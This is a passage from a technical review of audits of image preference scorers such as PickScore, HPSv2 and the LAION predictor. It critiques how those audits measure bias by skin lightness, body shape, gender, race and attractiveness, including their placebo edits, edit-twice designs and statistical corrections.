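Xu concludes that the LAION predictor and PickScore have a "fidelity preference": they penalise departures from the original picture rather than favouring a particular skin tone. He also warns against audits that use only generated faces. The warning is justified, since anyone who had tested only the 54 generated faces would have reported that the LAION predictor prefers darker skin.

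### The same shift outside the skin

The scorers might produce an inverted U for skin lightness because they respond to some artifact that the L* shift leaves on any part of a picture, rather than to the skin itself. Xu tested this by applying the same shifts to everything except the skin in the 210 photographs.

For the LAION predictor, the penalty for this placebo edit was 0.81 times the penalty for the skin edit (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.19). For PickScore, the ratio was 1.22 (0.91 to 1.62). Both intervals include 1, so neither scorer clearly penalises changes to the skin more than changes elsewhere. But the intervals are wide, and the LAION predictor's placebo penalty could be little more than half its skin penalty.

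Two more placebo edits changed the whole picture. One rotated the hue by up to 30° in either direction at constant lightness, and the other blurred the picture. These are the fidelity indices for all four edits:

| Scorer | Skin lightness | Lightness outside the skin | Hue | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor | +0.074 | +0.060 | +0.032 | +0.436 |
| PickScore | +0.088 | +0.108 | +0.095 | −0.354 |
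| ImageReward | +0.012 | +0.010 | −0.040 | +0.162 |
| HPSv2 | −0.0008 | −0.0020 | −0.0039 | −0.0132 |

Only the LAION predictor penalised all four edits. Xu therefore limits his claim to the LAION predictor and PickScore and adds that the size of the penalty depends heavily on the edit.

Darkening a face by 15 units produces the same contrast with its surroundings as lightening the surroundings by 15 units, so the skin edit and the placebo edit outside the skin share this side effect. The contrast can create a border that makes the face look pasted in, and a scorer that penalises this will penalise both edits. Hue rotation creates no such border, and PickScore penalised it about as much as the skin edit, so the border is unlikely to be the whole explanation for PickScore. For the LAION predictor, the hue penalty was less than half as large, but a 30° change in hue and a 15-unit change in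 lightness aren't comparable in size. Shifting the lightness of the whole picture would be a better control, because it uses the same operation as the skin edit without creating a border.

The blur test's "two directions" are a Gaussian blur and shrinking then re-enlarging the picture, but both make the picture softer. The LAION predictor's large penalty could therefore just mean that it scores sharper pictures higher, as an aesthetic predictor arguably should. To find an inverted U, the test would also need to include sharpened versions.

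Xu reports only the fidelity index for the placebo edits, although their asymmetry would help explain the skin result. If the LAION predictor also scored pictures higher when only the background got lighter, its asymmetry of +0.032 for skin would look like a mild preference for bright pictures. If it scored them higher when the background got darker, a preference for faces that stand out would be more plausible. The generated faces, which produced the much larger asymmetry, had no placebo edits.

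A placebo must also be harmless for its effect to count as the scorer's error. Huang, Song and Chen (2026) checked this more carefully in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*. They tested vision-language models that rate how well an editor has carried out an instruction, adding irrelevant cues such as stickers, borders and colour changes. They used other vision-language models and human reviewers to check that the cues hadn't damaged the edit. They also tested whether the checking models would notice damage, by partly undoing or blurring the edit in some pictures.

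Huang and colleagues also used a sham edit with a dose of zero, which proved essential because these judges don't always give the same picture the same rating. A saturation change moved GPT-5.5's rating of how well the edit followed the instruction by 0.58 points on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. The sham edit moved it by about 0.62, and asking again about the same picture moved it by about 0.92. The scorers in Xu's audit don't have this problem, so for them a zero dose mainly checks the file processing.

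### HPSv2 and blurred faces

PickScore's fidelity index for blur is negative, which means it scored the blurred faces higher than the originals. The average gain of 0.354 points corresponds to a predicted 59% chance that people prefer the blurred version. Xu calls this a mild sign of reward hacking, in which pictures get higher scores without being better. But blurring may also hide noise in ordinary photographs, and nobody collected human ratings of these pictures, so it isn't clear how much of the gain is a mistake.

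HPSv2's gain from blur is numerically much smaller, at 0.0132, but this is again a difference between unscaled cosine similarities. With a multiplier near 100, the gain is about 1.3 on the training scale, which gives a predicted 79% chance that people prefer the blurred face. With a multiplier of 50, the predicted chance is 66%. HPSv2 rewards blur more strongly than PickScore does with either multiplier.

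The confidence intervals support this without any assumption about the multiplier. All four scorers rated the same 210 faces, so we can compare them by dividing each effect by its own margin of error (half the width of the interval), which cancels the units. HPSv2's response to blur is about 16 times its margin of error, compared with 15 for the LAION predictor, 14 for PickScore and 7 for ImageReward. HPSv2 therefore responded to blur at least as consistently as the others.

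The same calculation casts further doubt on Xu's description of HPSv2 as "practically insensitive" to skin lightness. HPSv2 shows little sign of an inverted U, since its fidelity index for skin is only 1.5 times its margin of error, compared with 4.5 times for the LAION predictor. But HPSv2's asymmetry is nearly three times its margin of error, while the LAION predictor's asymmetry barely exceeds its margin of error. On photographs, HPSv2 has the clearest directional response to skin lightness of the four scorers.

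### What a fidelity preference could be

A scorer receives one picture at a time, without the original. If an edited photograph matched another person's unedited photograph pixel for pixel, both would get the same score. The scorer can therefore penalise an edit only for something visible in the edited picture, not for departing from the original.

The simplest explanation is that the originals were already close to what the scorer rewards. Photographers and cameras adjust the exposure until a face looks right, so a shift in either direction usually makes it look worse. The LAION predictor may also have learned to recognise ordinary photographs, and an edited face could lose points for looking less like one. Xu points out that Taylor and colleagues scored large image collections with the same predictor, traced how its developers built it, and concluded that it mainly measures photorealism.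 Their conclusion is consistent with this explanation, but a preference for photorealism doesn't by itself predict which lightness of a face will score highest.

If this explanation is right, the inverted U depends on the choice of base images as much as on the scorer. Base images that start away from the peak should give a lopsided curve, as the generated faces did for the LAION predictor.

### Why the generated faces gave a different result

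Xu has another explanation for the asymmetry of −0.211. He argues that differences in composition and lighting between SDXL's images contaminate the result. These differences could well distort comparisons between generated faces, but he measured the asymmetry within single images, so anything that composition and lighting add to both scores cancels. The differences matter only if they change the response to the edit, so that lightening affects a generated face differently from a photograph.

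The starting lightness could have that effect. Take an invented scorer that gives skin its best score at L* = 55 and takes off 0.007 points for every unit above or below. (This rate makes the second row land close to the LAION predictor's results on generated faces.)

| Starting L* | Change after darkening by 15 | Change after lightening by 15 | Fidelity index | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | −0.105 | −0.105 | 0.105 | 0 |
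| 70 | +0.105 | −0.105 | 0 | −0.21 |

Both rows use the same scorer. Faces that start at the lightness it scores highest produce a symmetric inverted U, but faces that start 15 units lighter make it seem to strongly favour darker skin.

This may not have happened in the audit. The prompts specified all six skin tones equally often, so the generated faces shouldn't all have started out light, unless SDXL lit them brightly or failed to produce the darker tones. The skin measurements do suggest that the generated faces and the photographs started from different colours. ITA, the skin-tone angle, rose by 3.35° per unit of L* on the generated faces and by only 2.05° on the photographs. For skin of equal yellowness, ITA rises fastest when L* is near 50, so the generated faces may have been closer to that value, which would be evidence that they weren't unusually light.

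If the LAION predictor gave its highest scores to one particular lightness, lightening should raise the scores of photographs of dark-skinned people and lower those of photographs of light-skinned people. Its asymmetry didn't differ significantly between FairFace's seven groups, although the groups were too small to rule out a difference. HPSv2's asymmetry did differ, but in the opposite direction from this prediction. It was positive for White and Middle Eastern faces and negative for Black faces, so HPSv2's scores favoured lighter versions of light skin and darker versions of dark skin.

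Other properties shared by the generated faces could explain the result, such as smooth skin, studio-like lighting or faces that fill more of the frame. As a first test, Xu could use existing data to plot each face's asymmetry against its starting L*, which would show whether light faces account for the effect. Comparing generated faces with photographs of the same starting lightness would then show how much of the difference remains.

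The result on generated faces is more than an artifact, whatever its cause. Developers use PickScore and ImageReward mostly on generated pictures, so a response that occurs only on generated faces still affects which pictures rank higher. For filtering a collection of photographs, the results on photographs are the better guide.

### How much the 54 generated faces are worth

The 54 generated faces come from only nine combinations of scene and seed, but Xu's confidence intervals treat them as independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the usual correction as a sliding scale. At one extreme, all the faces from one combination respond identically and count as a single observation.

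In that worst case, the LAION predictor's 54 results would count as only nine independent results. The standard error would be about 2.4 times as large, and a sample of nine also needs a slightly wider interval. The interval for the asymmetry would run from about −0.38 to −0.04, instead of from −0.269 to −0.153. It would still exclude zero, so the result holds for pictures of this kind.

HPSv2's results on the generated faces are much less certain. With a correlation of 0.5 within each combination, the interval for its asymmetry would run from about −0.0057 to +0.0003, and the interval for its fidelity index would also include zero. Xu counts three significant reversals between generated faces and photographs in these two measures, one for the LAION predictor and two for HPSv2. Only the LAION predictor's would remain significant with a moderate correlation. Even the corrected intervals are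 rough, because they are standard large-sample intervals, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using with fewer than a few hundred data points.

In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue that whether to cluster standard errors depends on how researchers sampled the data or designed the experiment. For a claim about SDXL faces in general, the scenes are part of the sample, and there are only three. Testing more skin tones or doses in those scenes wouldn't help much, but adding 50 new scenes with one seed each would.

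### Measuring the artifact

A regression can hold an edit artifact constant if someone has measured it. For skin lightness, Xu measured the share of skin pixels that the shift had clipped. Shifts of up to 15 units clipped no skin pixels, so the regression had nothing to adjust for. This rules out clipping as the cause of the inverted U, but not a visible border around the skin, or skin that looks too flat because every pixel moved by the same amount.

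Body width was harder to test. Xu generated 54 full figures with six body types and stretched or squeezed the torso to between 80% and 120% of its width, with the distortion fading out towards the head and legs. The LAION predictor, PickScore and ImageReward all scored the undistorted figure highest, with fidelity indices of 0.110, 0.078 and 0.040. These scores may reflect the distortion itself rather than a preference for a certain body shape.

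He measured the artifact by the largest sideways movement of any pixel, as a share of the picture's width. The median was about 15% for the narrowest torsos and 10% for the widest. In the regression, warping significantly lowered the score for all four scorers, while width had a significant separate effect only for PickScore. The LAION predictor's coefficient for warping is −0.813, which implies a loss of 0.12 points for the narrowest torsos and 0.08 for the widest. The average of these losses, 0.10, is close to the measured fidelity index of 0.110.

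Xu then compared the versions of each figure and found a correlation of −0.396 between score and warping, and of +0.004 between score and measured body width. He concludes that warping accounts for almost all of the inverted U and that the test does not measure how the scorers treat different bodies.

He is right to make no claim about bodies, but the two correlations are weaker evidence for warping than they appear. He measured width from the figure's outline, and the amount by which he changed the width explained only 2% of the variation in that measure. Such a measure would have a correlation near zero with the score even if body width strongly affected the score.

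The regression has a related weakness. Warping is zero at the original width and grows in both directions, so the warping term will absorb any penalty with the same U shape, whatever its cause. A scorer that penalised torsos out of proportion to their heads would give the same coefficients as one that penalised stretched pixels.

A placebo edit, which warps the picture without changing the body, could separate these explanations. One example is stretching a bookcase or a patterned wall beside the person by the same amount. Xu could also split the existing results by body type. If the scorers gave higher scores to a particular body width, broad figures should score higher when squeezed and slim ones when stretched. If they only penalised warping, every body type should score highest when undistorted.

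Using photographs of people with different builds avoids warping, but many other things then vary. Weightlifters, for example, differ from other athletes in build and presumably also in clothing and setting. In Xu's pilot study of 62 athletes, body shape was significantly related to the LAION predictor's and HPSv2's scores, but not after he controlled for height, sex and sport. The LAION predictor's slope shrank from −0.067 to −0.024. HPSv2's only went from −0.0012 to −0.0009, so it seems to have lost significance mainly because the estimate became less precise. With 62 people, that loss of significance is weak evidence that body shape has no effect on HPSv2's scores.

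### Three conditions for a pixel edit

Xu uses the comparison of skin and torsos to derive three conditions that a factor must meet before a pixel edit can measure a bias.

| Condition | Skin lightness | Body width |
|---|---|---|
| The edit can change the factor without touching composition, pose or background | Yes | No, because warping moves the surrounding pixels |
| The edit is reversible and adds no artifact tied to the factor | Yes, no clipping up to 15 units | No, warping grows with every change in width |
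| A continuous measure of the factor follows the dose | Yes, the dose explains 79% of the variation in ITA on photographs and 88% on generated faces | No, it explains 2% |

The conditions help in choosing which factors to test. Saturation and hue would mostly pass, while age, hairstyle and apparent gender would fail. The reversibility condition is too strict, because blur isn't reversible but is still a good factor for measuring how a scorer responds to lost detail. Passing all three conditions also doesn't guarantee a clear result. Skin lightness passes, but it is still uncertain whether the LAION predictor responds to exposure, contrast with the background or something else. A placebo edit should therefore be a fourth requirement.

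### Editing there and back

Generative editors can change age or apparent gender, but they usually fail the first two conditions. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) had the same problem with text in *RATE*. To measure how reward models for written answers respond to attributes such as length or sentiment, they had GPT-4o rewrite each text to change one attribute. GPT-4o also corrected typos, even though it was told to change nothing else, so the score difference included the reward for better spelling.

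Their solution was to rewrite the text a second time, restoring the attribute's original value, and to compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original text. GPT-4o has corrected the typos in both, so the bonus for correcting them cancels.

Reber and colleagues tested this with an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One of these scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also removed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it again to start with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that the initial vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer of zero. As they added more typos, the estimate from a single rewrite moved further from zero, while the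 estimate from two rewrites stayed close to it.

The same design would work for pictures in principle. Suppose an editor changes a man into a woman but also smooths the skin, and the scorer takes off 0.10 points for the change of gender and adds 0.40 for the smooth skin.

| Picture | Person | Skin | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base image | Man | Natural | 20.00 |
| Edited | Woman | Smooth | 20.30 |
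| Edited and edited back | Man | Smooth | 20.40 |

The usual comparison subtracts the base image's score from the edited image's score. This gives +0.30, which suggests the scorer favours women. Subtracting the score of the image edited back from that of the edited image gives −0.10, the true effect. For base images that show women, the researcher edits in the opposite order and again subtracts the man's score from the woman's. The overall effect is the average over all base images.

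Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right answer on average if two assumptions hold. The side effects have to follow the same distribution in both directions of the edit, and they have to add to the score without interacting with the factor. With f for the effect of the factor and g for the effect of the traces, the difference is

[f(woman) + g(traces)] − [f(man) + g(traces)] = f(woman) − f(man)

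The individual traces can vary at random from one edit to the next, because g only has to cancel on average.

For pictures of people, the assumption about direction is the more doubtful one. Suppose the editor adds a smile whenever it draws a woman and removes it when it draws a man, and a smile is worth 0.20 points. The edited picture then scores 20.50, and the picture edited back scores 20.40. The result is +0.10 because the smile counts as part of the change of gender. Editing twice removes only the traces that both directions share, so stereotypes that the editor applies to one gender still affect the result.

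Repeated editing can also add new traces. An image editor may smooth the skin a little more each time, whereas GPT-4o has few typos left to correct in its second rewrite. If the image editor's second pass adds another 0.15 points, the picture edited back scores 20.55 and the measured effect becomes −0.25. One remedy would be to run the woman's picture through the editor again with the instruction to change nothing. It would then score 20.45, and the difference would be −0.10 again.

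The additivity assumption fails if smooth skin raises the score more for a woman than for a man. If it adds 0.55 for the woman and 0.40 for the man, the edited picture would score 20.45 and the result would be +0.05. A researcher could check for this by smoothing the skin in unedited pictures of men and women and comparing the score gains.

Unlike the reversibility test in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023), the design doesn't require the editor to restore the original picture after an edit and its reversal. In the example above, the man can come back with smoother skin than he started with, as long as the woman has it too. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that an editor that never changes the picture would pass the reversibility test perfectly and be useless, so a researcher also has to check that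 the first edit changed the factor.

No published study appears to have used the edit-twice design on an image reward model. The nearest equivalent is in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), which examined how vision-language models' answers change when an editor removes an object from a picture. As a control, the study also passed pictures through the same editor with the instruction to preserve the content. Removing an object changed the answers more than this reconstruction did. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) took a similar precaution by having Gemini redraw real images before comparing them with Gemini-edited images, so that both kinds came from the same image model.

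Neither study measured a preference score, but a reconstruction would be easy to add to an audit that does. The reconstruction and the edited picture would each have been through the editor once, which avoids the extra smoothing from a second pass. However, an editor with nothing to change may copy a face almost exactly, whereas it has to redraw the face to turn a man into a woman, and again to edit the picture back. Running both comparisons on the same faces would show how much the choice of control affects the result.

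## What the tests show about gender, race, skin tone and attractiveness

Audits of apparent gender and race rarely include a placebo edit, but some have scorers rate the same pictures under many prompts, or compare several scorers on the same pictures. This rules out some of the explanations that a placebo edit would. If the woman in a kitchen scene happens to have a shinier saucepan than the man, she has it under every prompt, so the saucepan could explain a gap that stays constant across prompts but not easily one that reverses between "a nurse" and "a carpenter".

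### Gender gaps that follow the occupation

Abdel Magid and colleagues tested five scorers (CLIP, VQAScore, PickScore, ImageReward and HPS) on the three matched sets, CausalFace, SocialCounterfactuals and PAIRS. They used four groups of prompts. Two contained adjectives from psychological models of stereotypes, such as "warm", "competent", "powerless" and "traditional". The third contained descriptors from DALL-Eval, an earlier test of image generators, and the fourth occupations. Typical prompts were "A photo of a friendly person" and "A photo of a nurse".

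The researchers used their regressions to find the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps for each scorer. On average, 27.4 of the 30 named an occupation. Among the 30 prompts with the largest interactions between race and gender, the average was 23.4.

Occupations probably made up most of the prompts, which makes these counts less striking. The occupation list came from SocialCounterfactuals, whose finished version covers 158 occupations, while Abdel Magid and colleagues list only 39 adjectives from the two stereotype models. If they used all 158 occupations, 30 prompts drawn at random would include about 24 occupations, or about 19 if there were also 50 descriptors. The count for gender is higher than that, but the count for the interaction may be no higher than chance would produce.

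The direction of the gaps is better evidence. Abdel Magid and colleagues compared the gender gap in each occupation with women's share of its US workforce, using Bureau of Labor Statistics data. The scorers tended to give women higher scores in mostly female occupations and men higher ones in mostly male occupations. But men also scored higher in a substantial number of mostly female occupations, while women had no similar advantage in mostly male ones.

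A scorer could produce this pattern by combining two responses. In this invented example, it adds 0.01 points to a woman's picture for every percentage point by which the share of women exceeds 47% (roughly their share of all US workers), but subtracts 0.10 points under every prompt.

| Women in the occupation | Effect of the employment share | Effect under every prompt | Gap, women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
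| 90% | +0.43 | −0.10 | +0.33 |
| 50% | +0.03 | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| 10% | −0.37 | −0.10 | −0.47 |

The constant loss of 0.10 could come from other differences between the pictures, such as the slightly darker backgrounds behind the women in CausalFace. The effect of the employment share is much harder to explain this way. CausalFace shows only faces, so the scorers could rate every face under every occupation, which is called a crossed design. Because the faces are the same for each occupation, a darker background would have to raise women's scores as nurses and lower them as carpenters.

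The argument doesn't carry over to the other two sets, where the audit paired each occupation prompt only with pictures of that occupation. Stable Diffusion, which generated the SocialCounterfactuals images, may have been trained on few pictures of female welders and so produce worse images of them than of male welders. A reward model that scored only image quality would then also seem to prefer men as welders.

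The effect of occupations was weaker in SocialCounterfactuals than in CausalFace. Abdel Magid and colleagues suggest that uniforms and workplaces partly suppress the influence of gender, which is plausible, since a person in a welding mask already fits the prompt. But the units could also explain some of the difference. The researchers divided the scores by the standard deviation within each set, and scores probably vary more among pictures with varied scenes than among plain faces. The same gap in points would then equal fewer standard deviations in SocialCounterfactuals.

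Fewer occupations were among the largest gaps in SocialCounterfactuals, so other prompts stood out more. Abdel Magid and colleagues found large gender gaps for words including "dominated", "meek", "poor", "thug", "terrorist", "seductive" and "exotic". Many of these words also produced large gaps between racial groups, as did words for political and religious attitudes, such as "liberal".

### Rankings by apparent race

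For race, Abdel Magid and colleagues compared each group's average rank within the matched sets.

| Scorer | Ranking by apparent race | Does it depend on the prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | White highest, Asian lowest | No, it also holds for negative prompts such as "dishonest" |
| ImageReward | White highest, Asian lowest | No, it also holds for negative prompts |
| VQAScore | White above Black for positive prompts | Yes, Black above White for negative prompts |
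| CLIP | Smaller differences, with Black generally last | No clear reversal reported |
| PickScore | Smaller differences in a similar direction to HPS | No clear reversal reported |

HPS and ImageReward rank White people first even when the prompt is an insult. Abdel Magid and colleagues argue that this shows a built-in preference for White people. Their reading is reasonable, but an unnoticed difference between the pictures would also produce a ranking that doesn't depend on the prompt. In CausalFace, the Asian faces have the lightest backgrounds and the White faces have the darkest. The differences are small, but a scorer that gave higher scores to darker backgrounds would rank White faces first and Asian faces last.

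VQAScore's reversal is harder to explain by differences between the pictures. A dark background might raise a score, but there is no obvious reason why it would raise the score for "honest" and lower it for "dishonest". VQAScore has probably learned to associate the words with the groups.

Abdel Magid and colleagues caution in their audit that the matched images are "not strict counterfactuals" and often differ in earrings, facial hair or small parts of the background. They add that a true counterfactual for race isn't well defined, and that some prompts may be unlike anything the reward models saw in training. Their main defence is that the patterns recur across sets and prompts.

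Using three image sets guards against a flaw in any one of them. A GAN generated CausalFace, Stable Diffusion generated SocialCounterfactuals and Midjourney generated PAIRS, so the background problem in CausalFace can't explain the results from the other two. Using three sets helps less if all three generators share a flaw. If they all produce White faces in finer detail because they were trained on more of them, a scorer that rewards detail would rank White people first in all three sets. PAIRS also shows only Black and White people, so the finding that Asian people rank last comes from two sets.

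### What happens when a face becomes more attractive

Mannering and colleagues scored their 16,000 edits of 100 celebrity faces under the prompt "a photo of a face". The edits covered 40 attributes. The table gives the correlation between score and edit strength.

| Scorer | Trained on human preferences? | "Attractive" edit | Strongest other attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 0.68 | Chubby, −0.58 |
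| PickScore | Yes | 0.64 | Young, 0.56 |
| HPSv3 | Yes | 0.52 | Oval face, 0.47 |
| MPS | Yes | 0.49 | Pointy nose, 0.49 |
| ImageReward | Yes | 0.30 | Narrow eyes, −0.39 |
| CLIP | No | Not among the top five | Heavy makeup, −0.33 |
| LAION predictor | No | Not among the top five | Blond hair, 0.37 |

"Attractive" ranked first for four of the five preference models, though only narrowly for MPS. PickScore and HPSv2.1 are fine-tuned versions of a CLIP model. Adding lipstick to the same faces had a correlation of −0.31 with CLIP's score and +0.51 with PickScore's. Both models scored the same edited pictures, so artifacts alone can't explain the change of sign, which presumably came from training on preferences.

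The comparison doesn't show which part of the edit PickScore rewards, since the "attractive" edit may also make people look younger or their skin smoother. Mannering and colleagues acknowledge that editing may change such correlated attributes, as well as image quality. If voters preferred smooth pictures of any kind, PickScore could have learned to reward smoothness without learning anything about faces.

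The prompt made little difference. Mannering and colleagues repeated the test with an empty caption, the constant caption "a photo of a face", a template that named the edited attribute ("a photo of a man's face") and a caption that the language model Gemma 4 wrote for each picture. The correlation with attractiveness persisted with all four captions for PickScore, MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3. It tended to be smaller with Gemma's captions, and disappeared with them for ImageReward.

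However, a smaller correlation doesn't necessarily mean a smaller effect. When every picture has its own caption, the scores also vary with how well the caption fits, and this extra variation lowers the correlation even if the edit has the same effect. Comparing the average score differences in points for the four kinds of caption would show whether detailed captions reduce the bias.

### Photographs and newly generated faces

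Mannering and colleagues also checked photographs, which can't contain artifacts from the editing model. They used mainly HPSv3, because the other preference models had been trained only on generated images. Its score had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness both on CelebA-HQ, where each face is labelled attractive or not, and on SCUT-FBP5500, where people rated beauty from 1 to 5. Attractiveness therefore accounts for about 12% of the variation in the scores.

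In their LASSO regression on the CelebA-HQ labels, "attractive" kept a non-zero coefficient up to a penalty of 0.63, while the next label, "wearing hat", dropped out at 0.25. With standardised labels, the one with the strongest simple correlation always drops out last, so the fact that "attractive" did so adds little to the correlation itself. The gap between the two penalties is more informative, because it shows that the other labels have much less left to explain once the regression accounts for attractiveness.

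The photographer's skill could explain only the result on photographs, and flaws in the editing model could explain only the result on edits. These two effects are unlikely to have pushed HPSv3's score in the same direction by coincidence, so the model probably does respond to something about attractive faces. Neither test separates beauty itself from youth, makeup and smooth skin.

The correlations are smaller for faces generated from ordinary descriptions. Mannering and colleagues generated 50,000 faces with five models and used a neural network to predict each one's attractiveness. On the 9,000 test images per generator, the correlation between predicted attractiveness and score ranged from 0.07 (MPS on pictures from FLUX.2) to 0.35 (HPSv3 on pictures from Stable Diffusion v1.5). They reduced most of these correlations to below 0.1 by adding a correction based on predicted attractiveness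 to each score. For HPSv3 on Stable Diffusion v3.5, for example, the correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.09. But the correction can't separate a bonus for beauty from a bonus for good lighting that makes people look better, so it may remove some of both.

### Do people rank attractive faces higher?

To find out where the bias comes from, Mannering and colleagues recruited 51 people online and kept the answers of 47. Each participant ranked the faces in 20 sets of four. Some were told to rank them by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". They believed that AI had generated all the faces, but half were photographs of celebrities. They also rated how attractive, trustworthy and familiar each face seemed, from 0 to 100.

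The main analysis compared only the two photographs in each set. This avoids differences in realism between photographs and generated faces, although one photograph can still be better than the other. Participants tended to give the higher rank to the photograph of the person they found more attractive, both when judging fidelity (p = 0.0018) and when judging aesthetics (p = 0.0006). Trustworthy faces also ranked higher, but the evidence was weaker. Familiarity had no significant effect.

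The effect of attractiveness was larger under the aesthetic instruction in a one-sided test (p = 0.028). A two-sided test would give p ≈ 0.056, so it is uncertain whether the instruction's wording changed the effect.

The order of the questions is also a problem. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so someone who had just ranked a face first may have called it attractive to be consistent. Mannering and colleagues mention this limitation. Attractiveness ratings from a separate group would have avoided it.

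Mannering and colleagues used the same answers to simulate a leaderboard based on Elo ratings, which turn wins and losses into points. From each set of four, they took the less attractive photograph and the more attractive generated face. The generated faces finished 124 Elo points ahead, equivalent to winning about two thirds of the comparisons. With the more attractive photograph and the less attractive generated face, the photographs led by only 12 Elo points, but the difference in attractiveness was also much smaller (10 points instead of 34). The 124-point gap is probably too large, because they chose the faces using attractiveness ratings from the people who had just ranked them.

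If voters behave like this when they produce training data, a reward model that predicts their votes will learn to score attractive faces higher. The instructions to the original annotators fit this explanation. Pick-a-Pic asked users to click the image they personally preferred, while ImageReward's annotators had to consider fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness. ImageReward has the lowest correlation of the five preference models. But it is only one model, and it also differs from the others in its architecture and training pictures, so this comparison can't show that the instructions made the difference.

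### People doing everyday activities

Cai and colleagues tested CLIP, PickScore, HPSv2.0 and HPSv2.1 on complete scenes. They used FLUX, an image generator, to make pictures of people from seven ethnic groups performing 42 activities, such as baking or climbing, with 100 pictures per prompt. For 97 of the 100 pictures checked, at least two of three annotators agreed that the picture showed the requested attributes.

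To measure a gender gap, they scored pictures of men and women under a prompt that named only the ethnicity, such as "An East Asian person is baking". They standardised the scores and subtracted the women's average from the men's. To measure ethnic gaps, they used the prompt "A person is baking" and turned each group's average standardised score z into a share with a softmax:

P(group) = exp(z(group)) / sum of exp(z) over all seven groups

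They then subtracted 1/7, the share each group would have if all seven scored equally, to get the representation deviation score. This score ranges only from −0.04 to +0.04 because the softmax compresses the differences. The logarithm of the ratio between two groups' shares recovers the gap between them in standard deviations, though only approximately here, because the published figures are averages over all activities.

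| Scorer | Gender gap, men minus women | Highest group | Lowest group | Approximate gap between these groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | −0.07 | White | Indian | 0.35 |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | Middle Eastern | White | 0.55 |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | Latino | Black | 0.49 |
| PickScore | −0.12 | East Asian | Indian | 0.52 |

The ethnic gaps are therefore about as large as HPSv2.0's gender gap, but Simpson's diversity index, another of the study's measures, barely reflects them. The index is the probability that two groups drawn at random according to their shares differ. It would be 0.857 if all seven shares were equal, and it is between 0.847 and 0.850 for all four scorers, so the small decreases that Cai and colleagues report after preference training are not very informative.

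Differences between the pictures could explain much of the gaps in scores between ethnic groups. FLUX generated each person separately, without a shared layout, and may have given some groups different kitchens or more colourful clothes. Averaging over 100 pictures doesn't remove a difference that recurs in most of them. But the pictures can't by themselves explain why the scorers disagree, because CLIP scored white people highest and HPSv2.0, a fine-tuned CLIP model, scored them lowest for the same pictures and prompts.

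Cai and colleagues trace these preferences to the training data. They counted comparisons between a man and a woman and found that annotators preferred men for 18 of 26 activities in HPSv2's data and women for 11 of 18 in PickScore's. Chance could easily produce the second result, and even the first would be only borderline significant. The explanation works even less well for ethnicity. Cai and colleagues describe both datasets as strongly favouring White people, yet HPSv2.0 gave White people the lowest scores.

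A training experiment provides much stronger evidence that preference data can create a gender gap. Cai and colleagues built two datasets from the same pairs of pictures, one in which the man always won and one in which the woman always won, and fine-tuned CLIP on each. The gender gap went from −0.07 to +1.53 when the man always won and to −0.74 when the woman always won. Only the labels differed, so the pictures can't explain the difference. The sizes are probably exaggerated because the models seem to have been tested on pictures they had trained on. The 2.94 million training pairs match the number of ways to pair the benchmark's own men and women.

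### An older benchmark without a direction

Before these audits, Chen, Du and colleagues (2024) included a test for bias in *MJ-Bench*, a broader benchmark for image judges. They edited pictures of people in 80 occupations and 60 fields of study to vary age, race and gender, and for occupations also nationality and religion. An unbiased judge should give every version the same score.

The benchmark has three measures. Accuracy is the share of pairs whose scores differ by less than a set threshold. The other two are

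normalised dispersion score = 1 − σ/μ
Gini-based equality score = 1 − G

where μ is the mean score, σ is the standard deviation and G is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. CLIP reached 57.4%, 76.3% and 86.9% on the three measures.

None of the measures shows which group scores higher. The last two also depend on the average score, which is arbitrary for a Bradley–Terry model. If three versions of a portrait score 1, 2 and 3, the dispersion score is 59% and the equality score is 78%. Adding 18 points to each version's score changes no preferences but raises the measures to 96% and 98%. PickScore values are typically around 20 and ImageReward values are near zero, so PickScore would look much fairer even if both had the same bias. The later audits avoid this problem by using ranks, correlations or standardised differences.

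### Where studies of the same scorer disagree

The results for HPS conflict. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that it ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest. In the benchmark by Cai and colleagues, HPSv2.0 ranked White people last of seven groups and HPSv2.1 ranked them sixth, and both ranked East Asian people higher than White people.

The version of HPSv2 affects the results, at least for gender. On the same pictures, HPSv2.0 favoured men by 0.60 standard deviations and HPSv2.1 favoured women by 0.10. Abdel Magid and colleagues call their scorer HPS and cite the HPSv2 paper, so it's unclear which version they used. Their scorer rated White men above White women, as HPSv2.0 does in the other study. But neither version reproduces their scorer's ranking by race, so the version can't fully explain why the two studies disagree.

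Differences between the pictures are a likely cause. The inpainting studies discussed earlier concluded that HPSv2 favours vivid colours and rich detail. If FLUX draws White people in plainer clothes than other groups, HPSv2 could score them lower because of their clothes. CausalFace keeps clothing and background similar, which would mostly remove this effect. The prompts also differ. One audit used adjectives and occupations, and the other used activities.

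The results for CLIP and PickScore also differ between the two collections. CLIP ranked Black people last in the matched sets but fourth of seven in the FLUX scenes. PickScore scored White people slightly higher in the matched sets but gave East Asian and Black people the highest scores in the FLUX scenes. Scoring both collections with the same model files and prompts would show how much of the difference comes from the pictures. Until someone does this, anyone who claims that a scorer "prefers" one race should specify which pictures and prompts they used.

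The findings on gender are more consistent. PickScore slightly favours women in the FLUX scenes, and it also gives higher scores to faces with lipstick. The occupation effect doesn't contradict either result, because a scorer can favour women on average and still favour men as carpenters.

### Apparent race without skin lightness

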